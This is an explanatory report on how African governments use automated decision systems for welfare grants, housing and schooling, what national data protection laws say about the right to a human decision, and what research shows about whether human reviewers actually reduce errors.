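# Human review and the power to override or halt AI systems in African governments

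## Automated government decisions and who holds power over them

Public bodies in many African countries use software to decide who receives a cash grant, what a family pays for health insurance or which school a child attends. The software makes mistakes, and people who lose out want someone to review their case. Programmes differ a good deal in whether they have such a reviewer and what the reviewer may do. Officials who can correct a single refusal frequently cannot change the rule that produced it or switch the software off, and vice versa.

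An automated decision is a decision about a person that software produces using fixed rules, a statistical model or machine learning, whether or not an official signs it. Kaaniru and Orero, in *The Applications, Challenges and Regulation of Automated Decision-Making (ADM) in Africa*, also treat artificial intelligence as only one part of automated decision-making. The official's signature makes less difference than it seems to. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) points out that an official who accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it has left the decision to the machine.

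Much of the software at issue is simple. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant pays R370 a month (about $21) to adults with almost no income. To check that income, the grant agency sends a file of names to the banks, whose programs add up each person's deposits for the month and report whether the total exceeds R624 (about $35). Brenton van Vrede, an agency executive, described the check to investigators from the group Open Secrets as "a program that sums up all the money that came into your bank account", according to May (2026), in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, lost the grant in January 2023 after she received R1,000 towards her mother's burial. By her account, the program had added correctly, but it had no way to tell a funeral gift from a wage.

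The proxy means test, a more complex method, estimates a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as roofing, assets and household size. Statisticians usually run a regression on survey data covering both traits and spending to find a weight for each trait, then apply those weights to every applicant. Morocco's household score appears to work this way. Toutate (2025), in *Morocco’s Social Registry Algorithm Faces Technical Flaws, Budget Minister Admits*, reported that the budget minister, Fouzi Lekjaa, told parliament that the formula uses 38 variables in towns and 28 in the countryside, and that households scoring above 9.74301 lose direct support. (Another official answer, carried by Morocco World News, puts the urban figure at 35.) Lekjaa also conceded that repeated purchases of phone credit could push a poor family over the threshold. Morocco World News reports that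 scores above the threshold account for only 19% of refusals, while 42% result from a yes-or-no check on whether people had come under a family allowance scheme through a new job.

### Systems in use

Nobody has a full list of these systems. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) counts 234 documented algorithms in the public sectors of Latin America and finds no similar overview for any other region of the Global South. Kaaniru and Orero had to rely on anecdotal information because African institutions seldom publicise the systems they run. Researchers, reporters or ministers made the cases below public, and these cases show the range of uses better than how common each use is.

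- Morocco used its household score to pay about 3.8 million households, some 42% of all families, by the end of November 2025, by Toutate's account.
- Nigeria launched GovGuide Nigeria in May 2026, a voice and text assistant in four languages that helps people find government services, as the lawyer Glory Madueke described on allAfrica.
- Togo uses algorithms to help distribute welfare payments, according to Context's *How is South Africa's welfare algorithm failing the poor?*, a 2025 article from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site.
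- Kenya, which also runs a means test for health insurance, was by 2024 allocating affordable homes through its Boma Yangu portal, which builds credit profiles from phone metadata, psychometric data and social networks, as Kaaniru and Orero record.
- South Africa's Gauteng province, which contains Johannesburg and Pretoria, had by the same date a fully automated system that places pupils in schools by distance and other factors.
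- Zimbabwe's government entered a partnership with the Chinese company CloudWalk in 2018 for a facial recognition system.

GovGuide is the only chatbot in the list, and it guides people to services; the others bear on money, housing, schooling or policing.

### Where the human stands

With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect, as when a clerk reads a recommendation and decides whether to approve a grant. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect automatically while a person watches and can step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the second arrangement more exactly as one in which the process produces its decision without the person by default, but there is at least one possible course of events in which the person prevents, modifies or overrides the result. A supervisor who never intervenes can meet this definition as long as they were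 able to intervene, but someone who can only watch does not.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the role of a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reads aggregate figures. Ministers and treasuries mostly hold this role, and they learn of harm to an individual late.

Some systems make decisions without any human involvement, and the SRD grant system is one of them when it first decides an application. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judge Twala (2025) wrote that the bank check "is fully automated". People become involved later if the applicant appeals, but the tribunal responds to complaints and does not monitor the system, and a refusal stands until the tribunal acts. Van Vrede's explanation to Open Secrets was that the agency does not have the staff to assess so many applications in person.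 That is a serious reason, because about eight million people receive the grant, and a clerk who had to approve each of them every month would soon approve them without reading the applications.

### One refused application

Brenda Mtshali, a 58-year-old widow with six children, sells tomatoes in Soweto. Context reported that she applied online for the SRD grant more than half a dozen times and each time received an automated message reading "means income source identified". She suspected that the bank check had counted money her relatives occasionally lent her, though she was also refused in some months when she had no extra money.

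The rule behind those refusals came from the Minister of Social Development, who issues the regulations for the grant. They define who has "insufficient means", set the R624 threshold and list the checks that the agency may run. The Social Assistance Act requires the finance minister to agree to the provision of the grant, and National Treasury told the High Court that this gave it a veto over the regulations. The organisations challenging the rules replied that Treasury should not withhold its agreement unreasonably, and that it was up to the social development minister to set the grant's value. When the department introduced the monthly bank test in April 2022, it said that it had R44 billion to reach 10.5 million people and needed the test to stay within that sum, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*.

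Three contractors built the channels for the grant's first phase: Prosense Technology built the website, Vodacom built a menu that works on any mobile phone, and GovChat built a WhatsApp portal. Six banks hold contracts to run the income checks until the end of July 2027. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) combines the banks' answers with its own information, decides whether the applicant qualifies, and pays or refuses the grant.

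Mtshali went to her local SASSA office several times, where frontline officials told her to lodge her appeal online. She had 90 days from the decision to appeal to an Independent Tribunal, whose members the minister appoints. The regulations bar appellants from submitting anything the agency did not already have at the time of the application, so an appellant could not then add a letter from a relative confirming a loan.

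Two further bodies, the data protection authority and the courts, are outside the programme. South Africa's data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces the country's law on personal data, has a mandate to take steps to limit or stop the processing of such data, according to Open Government Partnership's *Digital Governance*. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in the High Court in Pretoria, and in January 2025 Judge Twala held several of them unconstitutional, including the bank check. The government appealed, which suspended the ruling, and the bank check has continued. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

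### Four decision rights

A decision right is recognised authority to take a given step, such as overriding or halting an AI system. Overriding a system means replacing its result in one person's case, while halting it means stopping the system, or one of its functions, for everyone. An appeal body can also replace results, but only after someone lodges a case and only on grounds the law allows it to consider.

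| Decision right | Who holds it for the SRD grant | What it does not give the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rule | The Minister of Social Development, with the finance minister's agreement | The tribunal's power to decide an individual appeal |
| Override a case | Unclear: SASSA makes the decision, but its local office sent Mtshali to the online appeal | Power to change the threshold |
| Decide an appeal | The Independent Tribunal | Power to admit new evidence or change the rule |
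| Halt the system | A court, by declaring a rule invalid; the data protection authority, by stopping the use of personal data | Power to write the replacement |

If Mtshali had won an appeal, the tribunal would have corrected only that one decision. The next monthly check would have added up her deposits in the same way and compared the total with the same R624 threshold. The court could review the rule itself, but it could not make the minister's decisions. Twala found that the government had breached the Constitution by letting inflation erode the value of the grant, but declined to set an amount because that choice belonged to the executive.

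Changing the rule does not help a person who has been refused any faster. When Toutate reported Lekjaa's admission about phone credit in Morocco, the remedy offered was to update the formulas once data from the 2024 census were available. That may spare later applicants, but it does not help a family that has already lost this month's payment.

Under South African regulations, SASSA "may use" a declaration from the applicant, a questionnaire and a proxy means test that includes the bank check. Read literally, "may" lets the agency halt one function, the bank check, without anyone else's approval, though a 2024 amendment that obliges applicants to supply bank details for the check suggests otherwise. The Institute for Economic Justice told Context that in May 2025 Treasury made SASSA's operating budget conditional on means tests for all social grants. If so, SASSA would put its budget at risk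 by dropping the check, even if the regulations allow it to.

Early on, applicants who disputed the bank result also had something like a route to an override. They could complain to a call centre, which passed the record to SASSA's technicians, who passed it to the bank's. The technicians checked whether the program had made a mistake. Van Vrede thought an error was unlikely, which is surely right as far as the program's addition is concerned. But Sibya's complaint was about what the money was for, and nobody in that chain had the authority to decide that a burial contribution should not count.

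### Conditions that make the problem harder

Welfare software makes mistakes in rich countries too, but in many African states large numbers of people work informally, so no payslip or tax return records their income and the government relies on indirect evidence such as bank deposits. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026), an opinion article, lists deposits that may not be income: loans, transfers within the household, funeral help, contributions to a stokvel (a savings club), and cash received for someone who has no account. Official registers are also incomplete or out of date. Van Vrede said that the tax records SASSA used could lag by 18 months. allAfrica reported that 2.1 million of the 3.3 million SRD applications refused in 2020 failed because the applicant's name was in the unemployment insurance database, and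 that SASSA later said up to 85% of those refusals may have been wrong. An official who wants to correct such a refusal may have no better record to use.

Most governments are mainly adopters of AI, according to the foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), and that affects who can explain or alter a system. In a Mail & Guardian opinion piece, Earl Joseph and Stanley Moloto describe departments that buy proprietary packages from foreign suppliers and lack the skills to audit them. Officials defer to what the screen shows, and suppliers cite intellectual property to avoid scrutiny. The SRD grant fits this description only partly, because SASSA makes the assessment itself using arithmetic that anyone can understand. It buys access from the banks to account information it cannot see on its own.

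Data protection authorities might step in from outside, but most are new and have few staff compared with the ministries they oversee. In its 2024 annual report, Nigeria's commission described "a strong suspicion" that many people had been refused benefits without learning the real reason. It singled out credit scoring as an area where firms ignore the requirement for a human decision-maker. Madueke, who quotes the report on allAfrica, asks who would hear an appeal when the government itself runs the system. In Madueke's interpretation, Nigeria's plans for a National AI Trust have not yet assigned that power to anyone.

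## The legal right to a human decision

Nigeria's regulator found that credit scoring lacked the human decision-maker that Nigerian law requires. Many African data protection laws similarly give people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one in which no human took a real part, if it has serious effects. Kaaniru and Orero, of CIPIT, the technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, found provisions on automated decisions in about 36 of the 40 African data protection laws they counted in 2024. The true number may be nearer 32, because an earlier passage of the same study lists four of the 36 countries (Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt and Seychelles) as having no such provisions. The 36 also include Morocco and Togo, which both use algorithms to distribute welfare payments. The study rates Uganda and Botswana as only partly covering the subject. Orero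 and Kaaniru's brief from the year before, *Automated Decision-Making Policies in Africa*, put the count at 30 out of 33.

The rule came to Africa from Europe in two versions. The European Union's 1995 data protection directive dealt with automated processing meant to evaluate someone's personal traits, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) has a similar list. Parliament passed it in 2013, after seven years of development according to Leipsig's *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*. Article 14 of the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cyber security and personal data, likewise covers decisions based solely on processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone. The European Union then replaced its directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article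 22 covers solely automated processing in general, "including profiling" (quoted in Centre for Information Policy Leadership, 2024). Kenya's 2019 Act and Nigeria's 2023 Act follow the GDPR's wording closely.

### What the statutes grant

In the acts.co.za text of the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (2013), section 71 applies to decisions that have legal consequences for a person or affect the person "to a substantial degree", and that rest solely on automated processing intended to provide a profile. It makes two exceptions. The first is for contracts, provided that the person got what they asked for or the organisation took appropriate measures to protect them. These measures are an opportunity to make representations and enough information about the "underlying logic" to make them properly. The second is for decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that specifies its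 own appropriate measures. The section does not grant a right to human intervention. Kaaniru and Orero describe the duty to give information as if it covered automated decisions generally, but the text applies it only to contracts.

Nigeria's version of this right is section 37 of the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions authorised by a written law that sets up suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person has consented. The data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must then protect the person's interests, including the rights to obtain human intervention from the controller, express a point of view and contest the decision. The General Application and Implementation Directive, a detailed directive under the Act, came into force on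 19 September 2025.

Kenya has the fullest procedure. Under section 35 of the *Data Protection Act*, a controller that takes a solely automated decision with legal or significant effects must notify the person in writing. The person may then ask the controller either to reconsider or to take a new decision that is not solely automated. The controller must consider what the person has sent, comply with the request, and report the outcome in writing. Asking for a new decision is the better option for an applicant, because the section does not require a human to do the reconsidering, and an agency could run the program again and claim to have reconsidered. The only time limit for automated decisions is the Act's "reasonable period", although the *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) give controllers seven days to answer a request for access to data and 14 to correct a record (both texts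 as published by Kenya Law). However, regulation 22 adds a right to human intervention, a right to express a point of view and a duty to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In Ghana, the person has to invoke the right. According to Orero and Kaaniru, section 41 of the 2012 Data Protection Act lets a person ask a controller at any time to ensure that no decision significantly affecting them is solely automated. If the controller has already made such an automated decision, it must notify the person, who can then object, and the controller must explain what steps it will take.

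| Law | What triggers the right | Exceptions | Human intervention | Chance to be heard | Explanation | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, section 71 | Legal consequences or substantial effect, from solely automated processing meant to provide a profile | Contract; law or code with appropriate measures | No | For contracts only | For contracts only | No |
| Nigeria, section 37 | Legal or similarly significant effects, from solely automated processing | Contract; written law with safeguards; consent | Yes | Yes | Not in this section | Right to contest, with no express right to a fresh decision |
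| Kenya, section 35 and regulation 22 | Legal or significant effects, from solely automated processing | Contract; law with safeguards; consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, of the logic involved | Yes, on request |
| Ghana, section 41 (CIPIT's summary) | Significant effect, from solely automated processing | Contract; legal requirement | Person may object to automation | None mentioned | None mentioned | Controller must state its next steps |

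### "Solely"

An official who approves 500 results an hour has about seven seconds for each, enough to read a name and press a key. A government that wanted to avoid these laws could employ such an official and say that a human had approved every decision.

Regulation 22 of the Kenyan regulations does not define "solely" in section 35 of the Act. Its definition of automated individual decision-making begins with the words "In this regulation", so it applies only to the duties in regulation 22. The definition covers a decision "made by automated means without any human involvement". Read literally, this would support that government, because pressing a key is a kind of human involvement. But on that reading the regulation would never apply, because every government system involves people. A fieldworker typed in the household's answers, a programmer wrote the formula, and a minister chose the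 threshold.

The Act's own wording is more useful because it focuses on what the decision is based on. If the official would have approved whatever the screen showed, the decision is based only on the program's output. A European court reasoned similarly about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies scores to lenders. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership reports that the court gave weight to the score's "determining role" in a lender's refusal of a loan, and held that SCHUFA had itself made an automated decision by producing the score, even though the lender gave the final answer. The ruling does not bind African courts, but lawyers in Kenya and Nigeria will probably cite it because both countries borrowed the European wording. Under the court's reasoning, the 500-an-hour official's approval would not stop the decision from being automated. An official who opens the file and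 sometimes departs from the score is in a different position, although how much time, information and authority real involvement requires is a separate question.

The first decision is still automated even if the applicant later appeals, because someone refused the distress grant goes without the money until the tribunal acts.

### "Legal or significant effect"

Refusing a grant to someone who meets the statutory conditions has a legal effect, and so does raising a household's compulsory insurance payments. Placing a child in a distant school probably has a significant effect.

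It is less clear whether the right covers software that only flags a case. A fraud filter might send one application in ten to an investigator and withhold payment in the meantime. Formally, only the investigator makes a decision, but a family that waits three months for food money has suffered a serious effect that the filter alone caused. The suspension is therefore better treated as a decision of its own, whatever the investigator later concludes. A chatbot such as Nigeria's GovGuide may waste someone's day by sending them to the wrong office, but it does not make this kind of decision because it neither grants nor refuses anything.

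If a bank's answer on the income threshold for the distress grant settles the matter for SASSA, the European reasoning in SCHUFA would make that answer an automated decision too. The applicant would then have a claim against the bank as well as the agency, which might help in practice because only the bank can see which deposits it counted.

### "Personal data" or "profile"

Kenya's and Nigeria's laws cover any automated processing of personal data, including simple arithmetic. South Africa's POPIA requires a profile, so it is harder to tell what it covers. Morocco's household score, which weights dozens of variables, would be a profile under any definition, but the bank check for South Africa's distress grant is a simple sum. SASSA could argue that adding up deposits establishes a fact about an account and doesn't evaluate a person. However, comparing someone's monthly income with a poverty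 threshold assesses their financial position, and POPIA's list of traits includes creditworthiness and is open-ended, since it begins with "including". A court could reasonably decide either way, though treating the check as a profile fits the section's purpose better.

A plain database match is even harder to classify as a profile. When SASSA checked applicants against the unemployment insurance database in 2020, it did not score them. A strict profile requirement would therefore exclude the crudest software from the law's coverage, even though such software produced this grant's largest known group of doubtful refusals.

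Household scores cause a different problem because they mix several people's data. If a son's purchases of phone credit push the family over a threshold, his mother loses her benefit because of his data. The Kenyan and Nigerian provisions can cover this case, since they require a decision that affects her and the processing of personal data, but don't specify that all the data must be hers. POPIA requires a profile "of such person", which a household score fits awkwardly. A programme that uses satellite images to choose poor villages and then pays everyone in them falls outside all of these laws, because it chooses the villages without processing any individual's data.

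### Decisions that a law authorises

All four statutes exempt automated decisions that have a basis in law. Because governments can write law, the right could have little force against the state.

The distress grant is a good test of the exception in POPIA. Its regulations provide for the bank check, so a law governs the decision, but the exception also requires that law to specify appropriate measures for protecting applicants' legitimate interests. The obvious candidate is the appeal to the Independent Tribunal, which does not allow new evidence.

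Whether such an appeal is enough depends on the meaning of "appropriate measures", which section 71 explains for contracts but not for decisions under a law. The government could argue that Parliament left the phrase unexplained on purpose, so that each public scheme could set its own safeguards. An applicant could reply that the same phrase in the same section should have the same minimum content, and that nobody can make real representations about a funeral gift to a tribunal that is not allowed to consider the evidence for it. The applicant's argument seems stronger. Without some minimum, any regulation that included an appeal form would satisfy the exception, and the minister who wants the automated check also writes the regulation.

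In Kenya and Nigeria, the exception for decisions authorised by law lifts the ban on solely automated decisions, but it does not obviously lift the duties that follow. Kenya's duty to notify the person and act on a request applies whenever a controller takes a solely automated decision with legal or significant effects. Nigeria's list of safeguards, which starts with human intervention, makes no exception for decisions authorised by law. Glory Madueke, writing on allAfrica, also reads the Nigerian section as requiring the safeguards where an exception applies. The GDPR is weaker here because it attaches the right to human intervention to the contract and consent exceptions and leaves authorising laws to supply their own protection. A Kenyan ministry authorised by statute may therefore automate its refusals, but on the text of the data protection law it must still give a refused applicant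 a human decision on request.

In South Africa, no comparable protection remains once the exception applies, apart from any measures in the authorising law. Ghana's right, as Orero and Kaaniru describe it, does not apply where the law requires automation. The exception can therefore remove protection from most government systems in those two countries, but only if the system is set out in law. A system that rests only on an internal circular, a procurement contract or a treasury's budget condition is still subject to the ban, because none of these is a law in the ordinary sense.

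Public bodies might instead rely on other exceptions, such as consent, though POPIA is unusual in having no consent exception. An application form can include a consent box, but the regulations on Kenya Law do not treat consent as free if it is a non-negotiable part of the terms or if the person cannot refuse "without detriment". By that standard, someone who must tick the box or go without a grant has not consented. Nigeria's 2025 directive requires explicit consent for automated decision-making, according to a summary by the lawyers Timi-Koleolu and Best. This presumably applies only when the controller relies on consent, since a directive could hardly abolish the Act's separate exception for written law.

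The contract exception might cover Kenya's Boma Yangu housing portal, because a successful applicant ends up buying a home. But the automated decision must be necessary for the contract, and a housing department whose officials could read the applications would struggle to show that automation is necessary and not just convenient. Orero and Kaaniru treat the allocation as an administrative decision, which would also open it to challenge under administrative law.

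Some public bodies have further exemptions. Kenya's general regulations do not apply to civil registration entities, so a person disputing an identity record can rely on section 35 of the Act but not on the additional rights in regulation 22. Nigeria's Act exempts policing, national security and public health emergencies from many duties, all in Part V. The right to human intervention is in Part VI, so as the Act is written, it still applies to automated security decisions unless the commission uses its power to exempt types of processing by regulation.

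### Enforcement

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *NDPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) repeats the findings that Madueke quoted from the commission's 2024 annual report, under the heading "Automated Decision-Making without Human Intervention". The commission writes that many controllers "seem to dispense with the requirement of a natural person". It accepts that organisations need tools to handle large numbers of applications for credit, insurance and education. It also reports that people hardly know that automated decisions are made about them. If the commission used the same passage in both years, either the practice had not improved or nobody had re-examined it. The entry names no organisation and gives no number of cases.

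The rest of the report suggests why a ministry might not feel much pressure to comply. The commission calls its approach to enforcement "restorative rather than punitive". It recorded 146 investigations in 2025, down from 213 the year before, and lists the sectors under investigation as health, social media, telecommunications, banking and financial technology, and hospitality. Of the 2,224 compliance audits in its breakdown by sector, 42 came from the public sector and 897 from finance. The maximum penalty for a major controller is the greater of 10 million naira and 2% of annual gross revenue, a formula designed for companies. For a ministry with little or no revenue, the maximum is probably 10 million naira. The commission does have some political backing, because President Tinubu ordered all ministries and agencies in 2025 to comply with the Act.

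There is less evidence from elsewhere. Orero and Kaaniru found no substantive case law on automated decisions in 2023, and no record of Kenya's housing system being scrutinised under the country's rules on such decisions. In a survey they cite, a third of South African respondents gave no answer when asked how they processed users' information and complied with data protection law. Ghana's commission can order a controller to comply after a credible complaint, but Kaaniru and Orero note that such an order does not apply to the software's developer. European regulators have gone further. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a private financial company €492,000 for failing to give meaningful information about automated credit card refusals, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

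The closest African decision against a public body comes from Kenya, and it rested on the duty to assess data protection risks rather than on the right to a human decision. The government had begun to introduce the Huduma Card, a digital identity card, without first carrying out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks that a use of personal data poses. Opponents went to the High Court. Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan legal organisation, records that Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the decision to roll out the card because it breached section 31 of the Data Protection Act, which requires such an assessment before high-risk processing.

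Litigants can use the same route against automated decisions. Kenya's general regulations class these decisions as high-risk when they have legal or significant effects, as Orero and Kaaniru point out, and the Act requires the assessment report 60 days before processing begins. *From principles to practice*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Nigeria's 2025 directive also makes an assessment mandatory for automated decisions with significant effects. A litigant will usually find it easier to prove that a ministry wrote no assessment than to prove a claim under section 35, which may involve arguing about the meaning of "solely", the decision's effect and the safeguards in another law. The Huduma judgment stopped a rollout for everyone, but an applicant who wants a person to look again at one refusal still has to rely on section 35.

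## What makes a human review effective

Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act entitles a refused applicant to a new decision that is not solely automated, but it does not describe the person who must make it. A ministry could give the file to a clerk who sees only the automated score, has a minute to decide and has never known a colleague to overturn a score. The clerk would very probably sign the same refusal.

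An effective review needs a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result, and no reason to fear punishment for reaching it. These conditions concern what the reviewer is able to do, so someone who always agrees with a sound system can still meet them. EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, instead calls oversight effective when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes. An agency has to apply both tests, because a reviewer who meets all five conditions may still make the results worse.

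### The five conditions

A reviewer needs evidence about the case, and an explanation of how the software works is a poor substitute. Buhle Sibya, who lost South Africa's distress grant over a burial contribution, needed a reviewer who could look at the deposit and hear what it was for. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. The clinicians chose worse treatments when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, easy-to-read explanation.

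The evidence should also come from a source other than the original form. Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers*, analysed 20,085 child consultations in Rwandan health centres where software guides the staff. They stress that the guidance is only as good as the symptoms staff type in. A decision based on a fieldworker's notes about a family's roof and furniture likewise depends on the quality of those notes, and a reviewer who only rereads them inherits any mistake they contain.

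The time a review takes depends on the question. Spotting a duplicate record may take seconds, while finding out whether three irregular deposits were loans may take several phone calls. The review also has to happen while a change is still practical. Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in Nairobi, uses a program called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes for errors. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda first ran the check as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes each part of the record.

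A competent reviewer understands both the subject and how the software tends to fail. In the Basque Country, according to EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence, and some followed it uncritically. Expertise in the subject is not enough on its own. In a study that EDPS also cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

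Reviewers can have formal authority to override a system but find it hard to use, as happened in Poland's job centres. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

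Fear of blame can influence reviewers even when nobody threatens them. Bail judges in Kentucky could already see each defendant's risk score before June 2011. That month, a new policy began recommending that they set no money bail for defendants scored low or moderate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases that did and did not receive the recommendation, before and after the change. The recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, although the score was calculated as before. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation share the blame for a bad outcome with the recommendation's designers. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

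In a grant office the same incentive would favour refusal. An official who overrides the software and pays an ineligible person is personally responsible for the mistake, while one who lets a wrong refusal stand can blame the software. Management targets can add to the pressure. According to the EDPS, many employees working on Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records from 2016 to 2019 to find overpayments, issued debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

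EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers unsafe. Several take one of these conditions for granted, such as that operators have the authority to decide or know what to do. Another is that software will refer unusual cases to a person. EDPS recommends that welfare software alert an official when, for instance, income records conflict with what the applicant declared. It also rejects the beliefs that people and machines naturally work better together and that a reviewer can make up for a defective system.

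### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system decides 1,000 applications and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 20%. A reviewer corrects half of the errors, which leaves 100, but wrongly reverses 10% of the 800 correct decisions, which adds 80. The final error rate is 18%. The agency has paid for 1,000 reviews, which changed 180 decisions and reduced the number of errors by 20.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of sound results that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Then:

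final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, which means *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. Here *e* is the error rate before review, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *w* is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse.

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more results than they spoil, which is harder when the system is more accurate. If a system errs in 5% of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong results and reverses a tenth of the correct ones will fix 25 and spoil 95, raising the error rate from 5% to 12%. This reviewer reduces errors only when the system is wrong in more than one case in six. A reviewer who reverses results at random helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

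Reviewers therefore do the most good where a large share of decisions are wrong. If 85% of SASSA's unemployment insurance refusals in 2020 were wrong, the upper end of the agency's own estimate, the reviewer in the example would have cut that share to 44%. Reviewing complaints can also give reviewers a higher share of wrong decisions to correct, provided that people who were wrongly refused complain more often than those rightly refused.

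The formula counts all errors equally, but a government may want to weight them differently. Refusing a hungry family is arguably worse than paying one that is slightly too well off. At a 5% error rate, reviewing refusals is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal does at least four times as much harm as a wrong payment.

How often reviewers agree with a system is a poor measure of how well they distinguish its correct outputs from its errors. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If the system erred in 5% of cases, perfect reviewers would agree with it at that same rate, and officers who never read the file would agree about as often.

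### How people handle a machine's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts, lowers the share of errors that a reviewer catches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's annotations. They were less likely to correct a mistake when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. An agency that makes staff justify each override in writing, but lets them approve with one click, discourages corrections by making them take more effort than approvals.

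*Bias in the Loop* (2025), apparently a report on the same experiment, adds that people who were more skeptical of AI changed more of its output, including some that was correct. Their skepticism raised both shares in the formula, but in that task they were still more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

Training may help people judge when to rely on advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did. How confident the adviser claimed to be influenced the cadets, but whether it was a human or a machine hardly mattered to them. Both factors had little effect on the public. The study did not test whether the cadets' training caused the difference.

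Public officials can also err by overriding too often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a US city who saw an algorithm's recommendation for each defendant and could reject it. The data ran from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

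The researchers estimated what share of released defendants would have missed court or reoffended if each judge had followed the algorithm while releasing the same share of people. The actual rate was 2.4 percentage points higher on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and considered relevant information it ignored, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges became stricter with everyone after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

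### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) uses such evidence to argue that governments should stop treating a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Of the 41 laws, bills and guidance documents Green surveyed, 20, including the laws of Kenya, Mauritius, South Africa and Uganda, restrict "solely" automated decisions. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". According to Green, all of them assume that people can oversee algorithms, but they rarely cite evidence for this.

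Green then argues that people mostly cannot oversee algorithms effectively. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding a nominal reviewer, and a right to request a person's intervention helps only those who know about it and are able to wait. Discretion lets officials defer to bad advice and reject good advice. Policies that call for "meaningful" review require reviewers who may disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh everything relevant. But US judges could already disagree with algorithms, often with poor results. Explanations can make people trust wrong output more, and automation bias persists even after training and instructions to verify. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an underlying problem in 1983. An agency adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check it, which is harder than their original job.

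Green concludes from this that nominal review does harm, since it reassures the public about systems that should not be in use and moves the blame for their errors to junior staff. Johann Laux, who studies oversight at Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that there is a human in the loop. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time and the chief's department had chosen to use it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an employee who is blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

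Green would therefore make agencies prove that their reviewers improve decisions before adopting a system, as part of a wider proposal for institutional oversight.

### Objections to Green

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used specialists on tasks that fitted their work. Thirteen studies are not many, and the bail judges were specialists doing their own jobs. Still, the survey gives good reason not to assume that a trained benefits officer will behave like a paid online worker.

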